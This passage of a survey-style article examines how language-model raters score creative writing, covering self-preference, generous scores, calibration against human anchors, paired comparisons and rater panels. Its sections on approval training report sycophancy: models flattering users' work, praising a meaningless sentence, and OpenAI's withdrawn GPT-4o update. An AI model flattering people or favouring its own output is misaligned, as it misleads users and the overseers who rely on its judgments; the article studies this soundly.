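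This result is also evidence against the idea that model raters generally prefer model writing because they recognise it. If the raters had recognised the AI versions without labels and treated that knowledge like a label, they would have chosen those versions about 40% of the time instead of 54.5%. Either they usually didn't recognise AI writing, or recognising it affected them differently from being told.

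The results fit those of Chae and colleagues reasonably well. Most of their raters also took points off work labelled as another language model's, and the label that raised scores was "your own", not "AI". Raters may therefore score AI writing lower in general but make an exception for work they classify as their own.

### How much of this applies to stories?

Only the two larger label experiments used creative material, and neither asked models to score complete stories. Chae and colleagues used story ingredients and research proposals, and Haverals and Martin asked how closely the writing matched a style rather than how good it was overall. The other evidence comes from news summaries, general chat, tests with right answers, translation, code and medicine.

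The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate self-preference applies to stories in principle, but applying it requires someone to decide which story is better. Lay and trained readers disagreed about the stories by 60 people and 60 models, so a vote for a model's story could be legitimate by one group's standard but not the other's.

The 89.6% figure probably doesn't carry over to fiction. In the tests by Roytburg and colleagues, the average drop was 99% for mathematics but 79% for general instructions and 68% for questions about truthfulness, so more self-preference may remain when answers are harder to check. This is a tentative guess, because other models decided which answers were better in those less clear-cut tasks.

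Tutone and colleagues found a link between Llama's scores and predictability, which is some direct evidence from fiction for familiarity. The link didn't hold among the models' stories alone. That could mean that predictability isn't the cause, or that Llama gave those stories so many 5s that their scores barely varied.

The medical results are probably more relevant to stories than the code results, since ranking eight competent answers takes judgment about style and emphasis as well as facts. They support the idea that a model tends to like what it would have written, whatever the mechanism. But they compare models only with one another, so they don't show how a rater would judge human writing.

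## Why is the general level of the scores so high?

A preference for model writing can't explain high scores for work that people made, such as the scores Llama gave the Reddit writers' stories or those ChatGPT gave the calculations. These scores suggest a high value of a in the earlier equation rather than a large bonus d.

The high scores have four main possible explanations. Training on human approval may have taught models to praise. A model that scores one work at a time has nothing to compare it with. Models may give credit for polish that human readers take for granted. Finally, the models' scores may be reasonable and the human raters strict.

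### How approval can turn into praise

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a model that has learned to predict text into a chatbot such as GPT-4o. The company first trains the model to imitate good replies written by people or other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. If people like replies that praise their work, those replies score higher and praise becomes more common.

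Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics of this process. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy for telling users what they want to hear.) In the ideal case, training changes the weights of replies that the model already gives:

**new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)**

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β measures how strongly training favors replies that earn more reward. Suppose a model grading a middling poem gives it a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, and the reply with the 4 earns one extra unit of reward. With β at 1, the odds of a 4 rise from even to about 2.7 to 1, and the average score rises from 3.50 to 3.73. With β at 2, the average reaches 3.88. A model already certain of the 3 would still give a 3. Training for approval can therefore raise scores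 most where the model is unsure, as it probably is about poems.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They used public reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict which reply people will prefer. On 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user earned more reward on average than replies that corrected the mistake. Selecting replies by reward increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so preference training can have either effect. Whether it raises scores for poems depends on whether people prefer replies that give higher grades, which they didn't test.

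In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five chatbots, including GPT-4, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. The comments were often more positive when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. This flattery increased during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2, but it was already present at the start, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

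The comparison used comments, not scores, and it can't show whether the chatbots were too positive when the user expressed no opinion. Model raters usually work without a user's opinion. A model could flatter the person it is talking to and still judge anonymous stories fairly.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of flattery involves GPT-4o itself. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the ChatGPT version noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

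The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives.

This account supports the idea that training on user approval can make GPT-4o flattering, but it is the company's early assessment, not an experiment that isolates the thumbs-up signal. It can't explain the high scores in studies that used the dated versions of GPT-4o, because those versions are all from 2024, though they may have had a milder form of the same problem.

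### Does flattery reach the scores?

Newer models still praise users too much. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a reply's praise exceeded what the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability. It found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. When users offered moral arguments, the rates rose to 53.9% and 41.9%. Claude's rates were only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. Claude also praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance."

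Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest marker of the Brazilian essays that Sunkavalli used, although one might expect generous scores for creative work because it has no answer key. A model that flatters users in conversation can still mark a stranger's essay severely.

Leniency also varies too much between models for approval training alone to predict it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for model raters on tasks outside creative work. The raters classified answers with an average accuracy of 96.5%, but on near-matches GPT-5.5 was never lenient and Gemini 3.7 Flash always was. Developers train nearly all chatbots partly on human preferences, so the details of that training must matter more than whether it took place.

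A cleaner test would give a model the same story twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the scores. Syco-bench, a public benchmark, does something similar with ideas and finds substantial differences between models. Results on its four tests of flattery are only weakly related, so a model that sides with the user in an argument doesn't necessarily overrate the user's ideas.

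Other experiments have varied whether a text seems to come from a person or a model. In a pilot test by Popov, a model scored identical non-fiction texts 0.24 points lower when the filename named a chatbot as the author than when it named a person. Earlier work cited by Chae and colleagues found that models most favoured texts labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and least favoured those labelled as an unknown author's. That order counts against the idea that models give anonymous work the benefit of the doubt. But none of these labels identified the user as the author.

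The most direct test would compare a model's scores for human stories before and after reinforcement learning, but no such test of numeric scores for creative work seems to have been published. One obstacle is that a small raw model can't apply a marking guide, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out. Comparing its scores with the finished chatbot's therefore wouldn't separate any tendency to score generously from the ability to grade at all. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by using the model from the imitation stage as the baseline, since it can already follow instructions. If its average score for human stories didn't rise after reinforcement learning, approval training wouldn't explain that model's generosity.

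### Scoring one work at a time

People who score many stories in a row learn how good the typical one is, so after ten competent stories, the eleventh looks ordinary. A model that receives each story in a separate request can't make that comparison, and may give every competent story a 4.

The missing information can come from a batch of unscored stories or from examples with scores. The unscored batch shows the model only which stories are better, while the scored examples also show it what score a typical story should get.

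In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scored examples on people and models. They used students' solutions to practical problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. At least three raters with engineering training had already scored each solution's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated their combined scores as correct.

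Seventy-two people with science or engineering degrees then scored some of the solutions. About half of these people first saw three other solutions to the same problem, which the earlier raters had given a 1, a 3 and a 5. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored the same solutions with and without these examples. The table shows how the new scores correlated with the earlier ones.

| Raters | Without examples | With examples |
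|---|---|---|
| Human experts | .44 | .47 |
| The two models | .60 and .67 | .74 and .76 |

The examples made no significant difference to the experts' accuracy, but they helped the models considerably. Experts without examples used more comparative words, such as "better" or "worse", when they explained their scores. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that these experts were recalling other solutions. If so, people already have solutions in mind to compare against, while the models benefit from being given examples.

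Examples made the models better at predicting the overall originality score but worse at separating its parts. The models also scored each solution for cleverness, remoteness from everyday ideas and uncommonness. With examples, these scores became almost interchangeable with the originality scores, with correlations of up to .99.

These results don't show that examples reduce generosity. Correlations can rise without a change in the average score, and the paper doesn't report a change in the average. GPT-4o mini also gave most solutions a 2 and hardly any a 5, so its scores weren't very generous to begin with.

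Examples didn't help GPT-4.1 judge Persian literary texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, reused the 200 short texts from the earlier Persian study, this time with five human raters and a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the model the highest-scoring texts as examples, then the lowest-scoring, then a mixture. Its scores stayed largely the same with all three sets, and agreement with people sometimes fell. If the model had simply lacked a standard, such different examples should have changed its scores, though a three-point scale could have hidden small changes.

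Modarres and colleagues also asked models to compare each text with a reference text. This was less reliable than scoring texts separately, because the results depended heavily on the choice of reference.

A comparison group doesn't always prevent generous scores either. ChatGPT saw all ten calculations together and still scored them generously. A fair test would have one model score the same human stories one at a time and in batches, without telling it to use the whole scale. If the two averages were the same, the lack of a comparison group wouldn't explain the high scores.

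A detailed description of the standard may also reduce some of the generosity. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the rate of lenient verdicts fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one. This suggests that some generosity comes from unclear standards, but those tasks had clearer standards than creativity does.

### Credit for polish

Most finished stories are grammatical, coherent and reasonably detailed. A human reader may take these qualities for granted and look for something surprising. A model that counts them as creativity will give nearly every finished story a good score.

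Here is an invented example. People's creativity scores are 30% polish and 70% surprise, and the model's are 70% polish and 30% surprise.

| Story | Polish | Surprise | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth but predictable | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Rough but surprising | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The model scores the first story too high and the second too low, although it has no general tendency to score high or low. If most of the stories in a study are smooth, the model's average score will be too high. Its scores will also be close together, because smooth stories differ little in polish.

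Llama's scores fit this explanation, since its creativity scores in the study by Tutone and colleagues correlated with elaboration but not with surprise. The people who rated the Persian texts seem to have given more weight to originality and attractiveness. Their creativity scores correlated at .58 with originality and .57 with attractiveness, but only .25 with elaboration. The model raters were especially poor at judging the attractiveness of these texts. Across seven models, their attractiveness scores had an average correlation of .07 with people's, compared with about .40 for originality and .34 for elaboration.

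Laverghetta and colleagues found that, without examples, GPT-4o mini's originality scores followed remoteness and uncommonness most closely, so polish is not always the main influence on a model's scores. But the study used short engineering proposals, which have less room for polished prose than stories do.

### Does training create a taste for smooth writing?

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two small open-weight model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories and chose between pairs of stories by the other family. Because the models chose between stories without scoring them, the results can show a change in taste but not in general leniency.

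Training made the models' own stories more predictable but did not clearly make the models prefer predictable stories. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, training raised no model's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point, though the data do not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

The word "creative" caused a stranger problem in a basic check, where the researchers paired stories with copies whose words had been shuffled. The table shows how often each model preferred the real story.

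| Model | Asked which is more creative | Asked which is better |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 95% | 100% |
| After imitation | 47% | 97% |
| After preference training | 47% | 98% |
| Final version | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, raw | 88% | 97% |
| After imitation | 13% | 88% |
| After preference training (final) | 40% | 98% |

After the imitation stage, Zephyr picked the scrambled version as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. A model that simply preferred polished writing would have usually picked the unscrambled version. Most of the other trained models tended to choose whichever story came first, so we can learn little about taste from their answers.

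Length is a more plausible explanation. With predictability held constant, doubling a story's length raised OLMo-2's probability of choosing it as more creative by about 0.3 percentage points before training and 7 points afterwards. For Zephyr, the increase was about 8 points before training and 14 afterwards. But when judging which story was better, OLMo-2 tended to choose shorter stories, and training strengthened that tendency. Both models have only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones such as GPT-4o may behave differently.

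Some preference for smooth writing is also reasonable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality and failed, because some of the stories contradicted themselves. When they rated eight pairs of stories without knowing how each story had been made, they judged the more predictable one more creative in six pairs. A rater that gives strange stories lower scores may be doing so because the stories don't hold together.

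An editor could test the polish explanation more cleanly by correcting and smoothing the prose of human-written stories without changing their plots. If the creativity scores given by models rose no more than those given by people, the explanation would fail for those stories.

### Are the people strict?

A panel's scores can also be low because of how it interprets the scale. Laverghetta and colleagues defined an uncommon solution as one that few people would give. If originality depends on this kind of rarity, most answers can't be very original, however sensible or well written. On some of the problems, the raters with engineering training never gave a 5. The two trained raters of uses for a shoe and a fork also gave few high scores. A model that uses 5 for "very good" answers will look generous next to such panels.

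But trained raters aren't always strict. They gave the five-sentence stories written by people much higher scores than either the lay readers or the model raters did. Strict training also can't explain why the volunteers scored so far below Llama, since they were mostly ordinary readers and their instructions didn't reserve high scores for rare ideas.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that every model it tested tended to favour certain scores. When the researchers labelled the scale with Roman numerals, GPT-4o's scores usually agreed better with the reference scores, while those of DeepSeek and Qwen models generally agreed less well. The labels should make no difference if a model first judges the work and then picks the matching number. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore come from how each turns an opinion into a score.

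### What can an outside criterion settle?

A model is generous only relative to a panel, so its average score alone can't show whether the model or the panel is right. Comparing models shows a little more. On the Estonian ninth-grade essays, which were scored out of 27, GPT-4.1's average was 5.37 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so at most one of them can match any given standard.

To show that a model is too generous, and not just more generous than a particular panel, a study needs a standard that doesn't depend on how strictly the panel marks. The test on 90 poems used place of publication as one such standard. The Polish legal exam provides a clearer one, because an answer that cites nonexistent articles deserves few marks for legal provisions, however strict the committee is.

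*Beyond Consensus* (2025) shows the same kind of error on a larger scale. Models checked whether feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students was valid. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If half of the feedback were invalid, such a rater would still accept more than 85% of the total. The models were lenient because they misjudged the work, not because they used a rating scale differently from humans.

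Outside criteria can settle narrower questions about creativity. Researchers can count how many people suggest the same use for a fork and check whether a model overrates common ideas. They can also check whether a magazine accepts the stories that a model rates as publishable. Neither test would show whether a story deserves a 3 or a 4 for creativity, because those numbers have no meaning until someone defines them.

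### The harsh cases

Of the possible explanations, approval training fits worst with the cases where models mark harshly. It should raise marks for essays as well as stories, yet GPT-4o marked the American students' essays lower than people did. Models might flatter only the user and treat an official marking task differently, but someone would have to show that a model gives an essay a higher mark when told the user wrote it. A general habit of praise also doesn't explain the result in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), where a model scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than people did but scored its own feedback higher than they did.

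The lack of a comparison group fits better because it could make scores either higher or lower. A model that isn't given the usual standard applies its own, which may be stricter or more lenient than the panel's. That would explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the younger Estonian students harshly and the older ones generously.

The idea that polished writing raises scores is consistent with the low marks for essays by language learners, whose grammar Llama 3.1 marked especially harshly. It doesn't explain as well why GPT-4o gave hardly any of the best American essays the top mark, though many were presumably well written.

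Human standards could explain a model's harshness as easily as its generosity, since any model looks severe next to a lenient panel. Without a second panel for comparison, this explanation can fit any result. The two trained markers of Sunkavalli's American essays gave nearly the same average marks, but both had learned the same marking guide and could have been equally lenient. Having markers from another examination board score the same essays could show how much of the models' severity depends on that shared standard.

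## How can generous scores be corrected?

Researchers can correct a model rater's generous scores without knowing why it is generous, but the right correction depends on the type of error. In the earlier equation, *a* shifts every score, a value of *b* below 1 shrinks the differences between works, and *d* is a bonus for works by a language model. The table shows which of these errors each remedy can remove.

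| Remedy | Shift in level (a) | Compression (b) | Preference for model writing (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average excess | Yes | No | No |
| Fit a straight line to human scores | Yes | Yes, with the right slope | No |
| Fit human and model works separately | Yes | Yes, with the right slope | Yes, on average, if authorship is known |
| Compare works in pairs | Yes | Partly | No |
| Average over the model's possible scores | No | Recovers some differences lost to rounding | No |
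| Ask the same model repeatedly | No | No | No |
| Use a rater from another company | No | No | Only favouritism towards its own text |

With the first three remedies, the corrected scores also reflect the standards of the people who supplied the original scores. A model corrected to match the published poets' scores would rate the science-fiction poems much lower than one corrected to match the students' scores.

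### Calibration with human scores

Calibration needs a sample of works, called anchors, that both people and the model have scored. If H is the people's average on the anchors and M is the model's, the simplest correction is a mean offset:

**corrected score = model score + (H − M)**

A linear fit also stretches or shrinks the differences between scores, by a factor k:

**corrected score = H + k × (model score − M)**

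Suppose people score four anchor stories 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the model scores them 6, 7, 8 and 9. H is 5 and M is 7.5, so the offset is −2.5. The model's scores are half as far apart as people's, so k is 2. The last column applies both corrections to a new story that only the model has scored.

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | New story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | – |
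| Model | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| After the offset | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| After the linear fit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The offset gets the average right but leaves the weakest story 1.5 points too high and the strongest 1.5 points too low. The linear fit removes both errors.

Because real scores contain noise, there are two sensible choices of k. The first is the standard deviation of the human scores divided by that of the model's scores, which gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human scores. The second is this ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. It gives the least-squares line, which minimizes the average squared error but leaves the scores compressed. With a correlation of .5, they are half as spread out as the human scores.

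### How well did calibration work on real essays?

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Brazilian essays by fitting each correction to a set of anchors, applying it to 400 other essays, and repeating the process 200 times. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) averaged over the twelve models.

| Correction | Anchors | Typical error (out of 1000) |
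|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear fit | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

The equipercentile method matches ranks, so an essay that the model scores above 90% of the others gets the mark that is above 90% of the human marks. Sunkavalli attributes the method's larger error to overfitting, in which it followed chance features of the anchors, but the spread of the scores may be a simpler explanation. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' marks correlated with them at about .52 on average. Based on those two numbers alone, a correction that restores the full human spread should leave an error of about 177 points, and a least-squares line should leave about 154. The trial found almost exactly these errors. The equipercentile method probably restored the spread,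 and the linear fit probably had a smaller error because it kept the scores close together.

No straight-line correction could have done much better than 154, because such a correction can't change how well the model's scores correlate with people's. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays.

When the model and people typically differ by 160 points on an essay, even after the average difference is removed, an offset based on ten anchor essays will be wrong by about 50 points (160 / √10), compared with 16 points for 100 essays. Ten anchors still look nearly as good as 100 in the table because disagreements over single essays are much larger, so the offset's error hardly changes the typical error. But it shifts every score in the same direction, which can matter a great deal at a pass mark.

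With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged by the human marks. An offset calculated from 100 anchors cut the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%, so wrong decisions fell from 57% of all essays to 26%. The linear fit did no better. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models is fit to make such decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

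A correction may also no longer be accurate when the model changes, because a new version can give different scores. Sunkavalli recommends keeping a set of anchor essays and rescoring them with each version. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear correction with a flexible one based on a neural network. With 100 anchors, the linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as the flexible one. But when a model compresses scores more at the ends of the scale than in the middle, a linear correction leaves a curved error that more anchors won't remove. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) makes a related argument for treating scores as ordered grades instead of exact quantities.

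A correction based only on a model's scores can't distinguish between stories that received the same score. Llama gave all 100 model-written stories a 5 for creativity, so any such correction would give all 100 the same new score.

### One offset for two kinds of author

When some works are by people and others by models, subtracting a single offset from every score corrects the average but does not remove the preference for model writing. The uses for a shoe and a fork that Domanti and colleagues collected are an example. The students' averages below are the estimates from the section on length and detail.

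| Scores | Students' ideas | GPT-4o's ideas | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.05 | 1.99 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o, uncorrected | 2.75 | 3.49 | +0.74 |
| Offset from the students' ideas (−0.70) | 2.05 | 2.79 | +0.74 |
| Offset from the whole list (−1.29) | 1.46 | 2.20 | +0.74 |
| A separate offset for each source | 2.05 | 1.99 | −0.06 |

The offset calculated from the whole list makes GPT-4o's overall average match the human average, but it pushes the students' ideas well below their human scores. This happens because GPT-4o's own ideas make up nearly three quarters of the list and so largely determine the offset. A linear fit to the whole list wouldn't solve the problem either, because with a positive k it can shrink the lead of GPT-4o's ideas over the students' but not reverse it.

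Separate offsets restore the human averages for both sources, but they can be applied only if someone knows who wrote each work. The organisers of a story competition usually don't, and a person and a model may have written some entries together. The offsets also correct only the averages. If GPT-4o rewards long explanations, its own ideas with the longest explanations will still score too high.

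Removing whatever the rater overvalues works without knowing the author, but cutting answers to their core ideas can remove part of the idea too.

### Comparing works instead of scoring them

In a paired judgment, the model sees two works together and picks the better one, so it can't give both a 5. It should see every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because many models favour either the first work or the second. A Bradley–Terry model, like the one for the advertising texts, can then turn the choices into a score for each work.

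*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with direct scoring on political texts. When open-weight models scored texts directly from 1 to 9, their scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Paired judgments produced better measurements but require more requests. A hundred stories make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 requests if each pair is judged in both orders, so researchers usually test only a sample of the pairs.

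For fiction, the largest test is by Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*. They took stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and treated readers' upvotes as a sign of quality. They designed the pairs to reduce several distortions:

- both stories had at least ten upvotes, and the two totals differed by at least 25%;
- the more popular story was also the newer one, so it hadn't simply had longer to collect votes;
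- the preferred story was the shorter one about as often as the longer one.

The last rule mattered because the preferred story was longer in 65% of the pairs before balancing. A small model trained without this rule strongly preferred longer stories.

The result was 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer test pairs. Guessing would agree with readers 50% of the time.

| Rater | Agreement with readers |
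|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained rater | 73% |
| Best trained raters, one of them a Llama 8B | 78% |

Training raised a small Llama model from near the bottom of the table to the top. Teaching a trained rater to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The training did not carry over well to writing by models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 premises, and a trained rater picked the best and worst for each. People preferred the story it picked as best to the one it picked as worst only 56% of the time. The researchers also tried the trained rater on five public tests made up largely of edited or model-written text. On four of them, including pairs from the test with *The New Yorker* stories, it scored between 47% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

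LitBench offers a way to learn what one group of readers likes in human stories, but it does not correct a preference for model writing. A model trained on pairs of one human story and one model story might do better, if the right readers had chosen between them.

Paired judgments can also be consistent but wrong. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had a model compare 30 pairs of creative texts. The model gave the same verdict on creative quality 83% of the time when the order of the texts was swapped, but it agreed with a human reviewer on only 40% of the pairs. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would match the reviewer less than 50% of the time. Each pair had only one reviewer, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

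### Separating the analysis from the score

A rater may give a polished answer a high score because the polish is in front of it when it chooses the number. CreaEval, the system that *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* introduced in September 2026, keeps the answer out of sight at that point. It works in two phases:

1. One model reads the answer a step at a time and writes down evidence about each quality, along with a short summary that it carries forward to the next step.
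2. A second model gives the scores. It receives the evidence, the task and the marking guide, but never the answer itself.

In one example, the evidence on an answer's choice of problem described the problem as "a minor issue" of "low importance". The second model gave the choice 6 out of 10.

The main test used 200 answers to a six-step task about imagined futures, such as an ocean full of plastic. Each answer lists challenges, chooses one, proposes solutions and develops a plan. Two human experts had scored all the answers. The table shows how closely four model raters agreed with the experts on average, for the full system and for versions with a part removed. Kappa is quadratically weighted.

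| Version | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | .69 | .64 |
| No summary carried forward | .57 | .49 |
| Direct scoring, with no written evidence | .33 | .24 |
| Analysis and scoring by one model | .29 | .21 |
| Evidence for all six steps at once | −.01 | .01 |

CreaEval more than doubled the .33 correlation of direct scoring. Calibration can't explain that gain, because a linear fit would leave the correlation unchanged. CreaEval also beat a smaller model trained on part of the same data, which reached a kappa of .47.

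For the originality of proposed solutions, kappa rose from .32 with direct scoring to .70 with CreaEval. Direct scores clustered near the top of the scale, while CreaEval's were distributed much more like the experts'. The paper shows the distributions in a chart but doesn't give the averages, so we don't know how many points of leniency CreaEval removed. For the originality of short stories, kappa rose from .25 to .62.

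Some of the improvement may come from spelling out what matters in each step, which a person could also do in a better marking guide. But the single-model version also wrote an analysis, and it did no better than direct scoring. This suggests hiding the answer matters, though that version differed from the full system in other ways.

CreaEval took 173 seconds to score a typical answer, compared with 30 for direct scoring, and used about three times as many tokens. It weakened the link between a plan's length and its development score by only about 6%. If the first model's notes favor familiar phrasing, the second model's scores can too. The four raters agreed closely with one another partly because they all read the same notes.

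### Reading all of the model's possible scores

Most studies keep only the score that the model writes and discard the probabilities it computed for the other numbers on the scale. The alternative is to average over all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

**score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)**

Here P(4) is the probability that the model gives a 4. Take two invented stories:

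| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0 | 0 | .05 | .55 | .40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Story B | 0 | .05 | .35 | .55 | .05 | 4 | 3.60 |

The most likely score is 4 for both, so they tie. The averages show that the model leaned towards a 5 for the first and a 3 for the second.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely score from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the average of its score distribution. The model scored each chatbot answer in a pair separately, from 1 to 9. A method earned full credit for scoring the better answer higher and half credit for a tie. Accuracy was 84% with the most likely score and 88% with the average. The most likely scores tied in 17% of the pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those, which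 accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

Asking GPT-4o to explain itself first concentrated its probabilities more on a single number, so the gain from averaging was about two points instead of four.

These tests used general questions, but two other studies support the same method. Licht and colleagues found that averaged scores measured political texts better than paired judgments did. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that use the whole distribution of scores usually work better than taking the single most likely score.

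Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, recovers differences that whole numbers hide. It might separate some of the stories to which Llama gave a 5, if the model was 99% sure of one and 60% sure of another. It doesn't correct a model that is confident in scores that are too generous. The method needs access to the probabilities, but without it, one can estimate the same average by running the model many times at a temperature of 1. When the probabilities are available, a scale that stops at 9 is easier to use because some models write two-digit numbers as two tokens.

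### Why don't more votes help?

Averaging repeated runs of one model doesn't remove its generous bias, because every run shares it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of .94 to .97 between the errors of repeated votes by small Qwen models. For one of these models, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46% to 48%.

Panels of different models do somewhat better, but much less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it contradicts it. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k raters is worth:

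**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)**

The average correlation between two raters' errors (φ) was .391 on the main dataset, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1 / .391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

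Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models judging general chatbot answers gave as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

Weighting raters differently for each work may help a little. Liu and colleagues trained a system to set these weights, and its rank correlation with the reference scores was on average .04 higher than the best single rater's. Kohli found almost no benefit from standard weighting methods.

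None of these tests used creative writing, but the scores in earlier sections also suggest that a panel of models can't cancel a bias its members share, even if it cancels their individual ones. Averaging all twelve of Sunkavalli's models would still put the Brazilian essays 88 points below their human marks, because eleven of the twelve were harsh. The three model raters of the five-sentence stories came from three different companies, and their combined scores still favoured the models' stories by 1.85 points.

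### Raters from outside the family

Using a rater model from a different company than the writer model is a sensible precaution against a model favouring its own text. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used outside raters to measure this bias, then tested a way to reduce it.

Twenty models answered 100 general requests, about a third of which asked for a piece of writing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored them from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. The measure of bias was:

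**self-preference = how often it chose its own answer − how often it chose a given answer when both were by other models**

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −22.9 points.

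The subtraction probably doesn't remove general tastes in style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. In a pair of other models' answers, the choice of which one to count is arbitrary, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the rater gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistency, but a model whose style appeals to every rater would still seem biased towards itself. The outside raters' scores are also an imperfect measure of quality, with a rank correlation of .66 between the two.

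The proposed remedy replaces overall scores with five forced choices between two answers. The rater picks the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that wins at least three of the five comparisons is the overall winner. The idea is that one attractive feature, such as familiar formatting, can raise all five marks when a model scores an answer alone, but has less influence when the model must make five separate choices.

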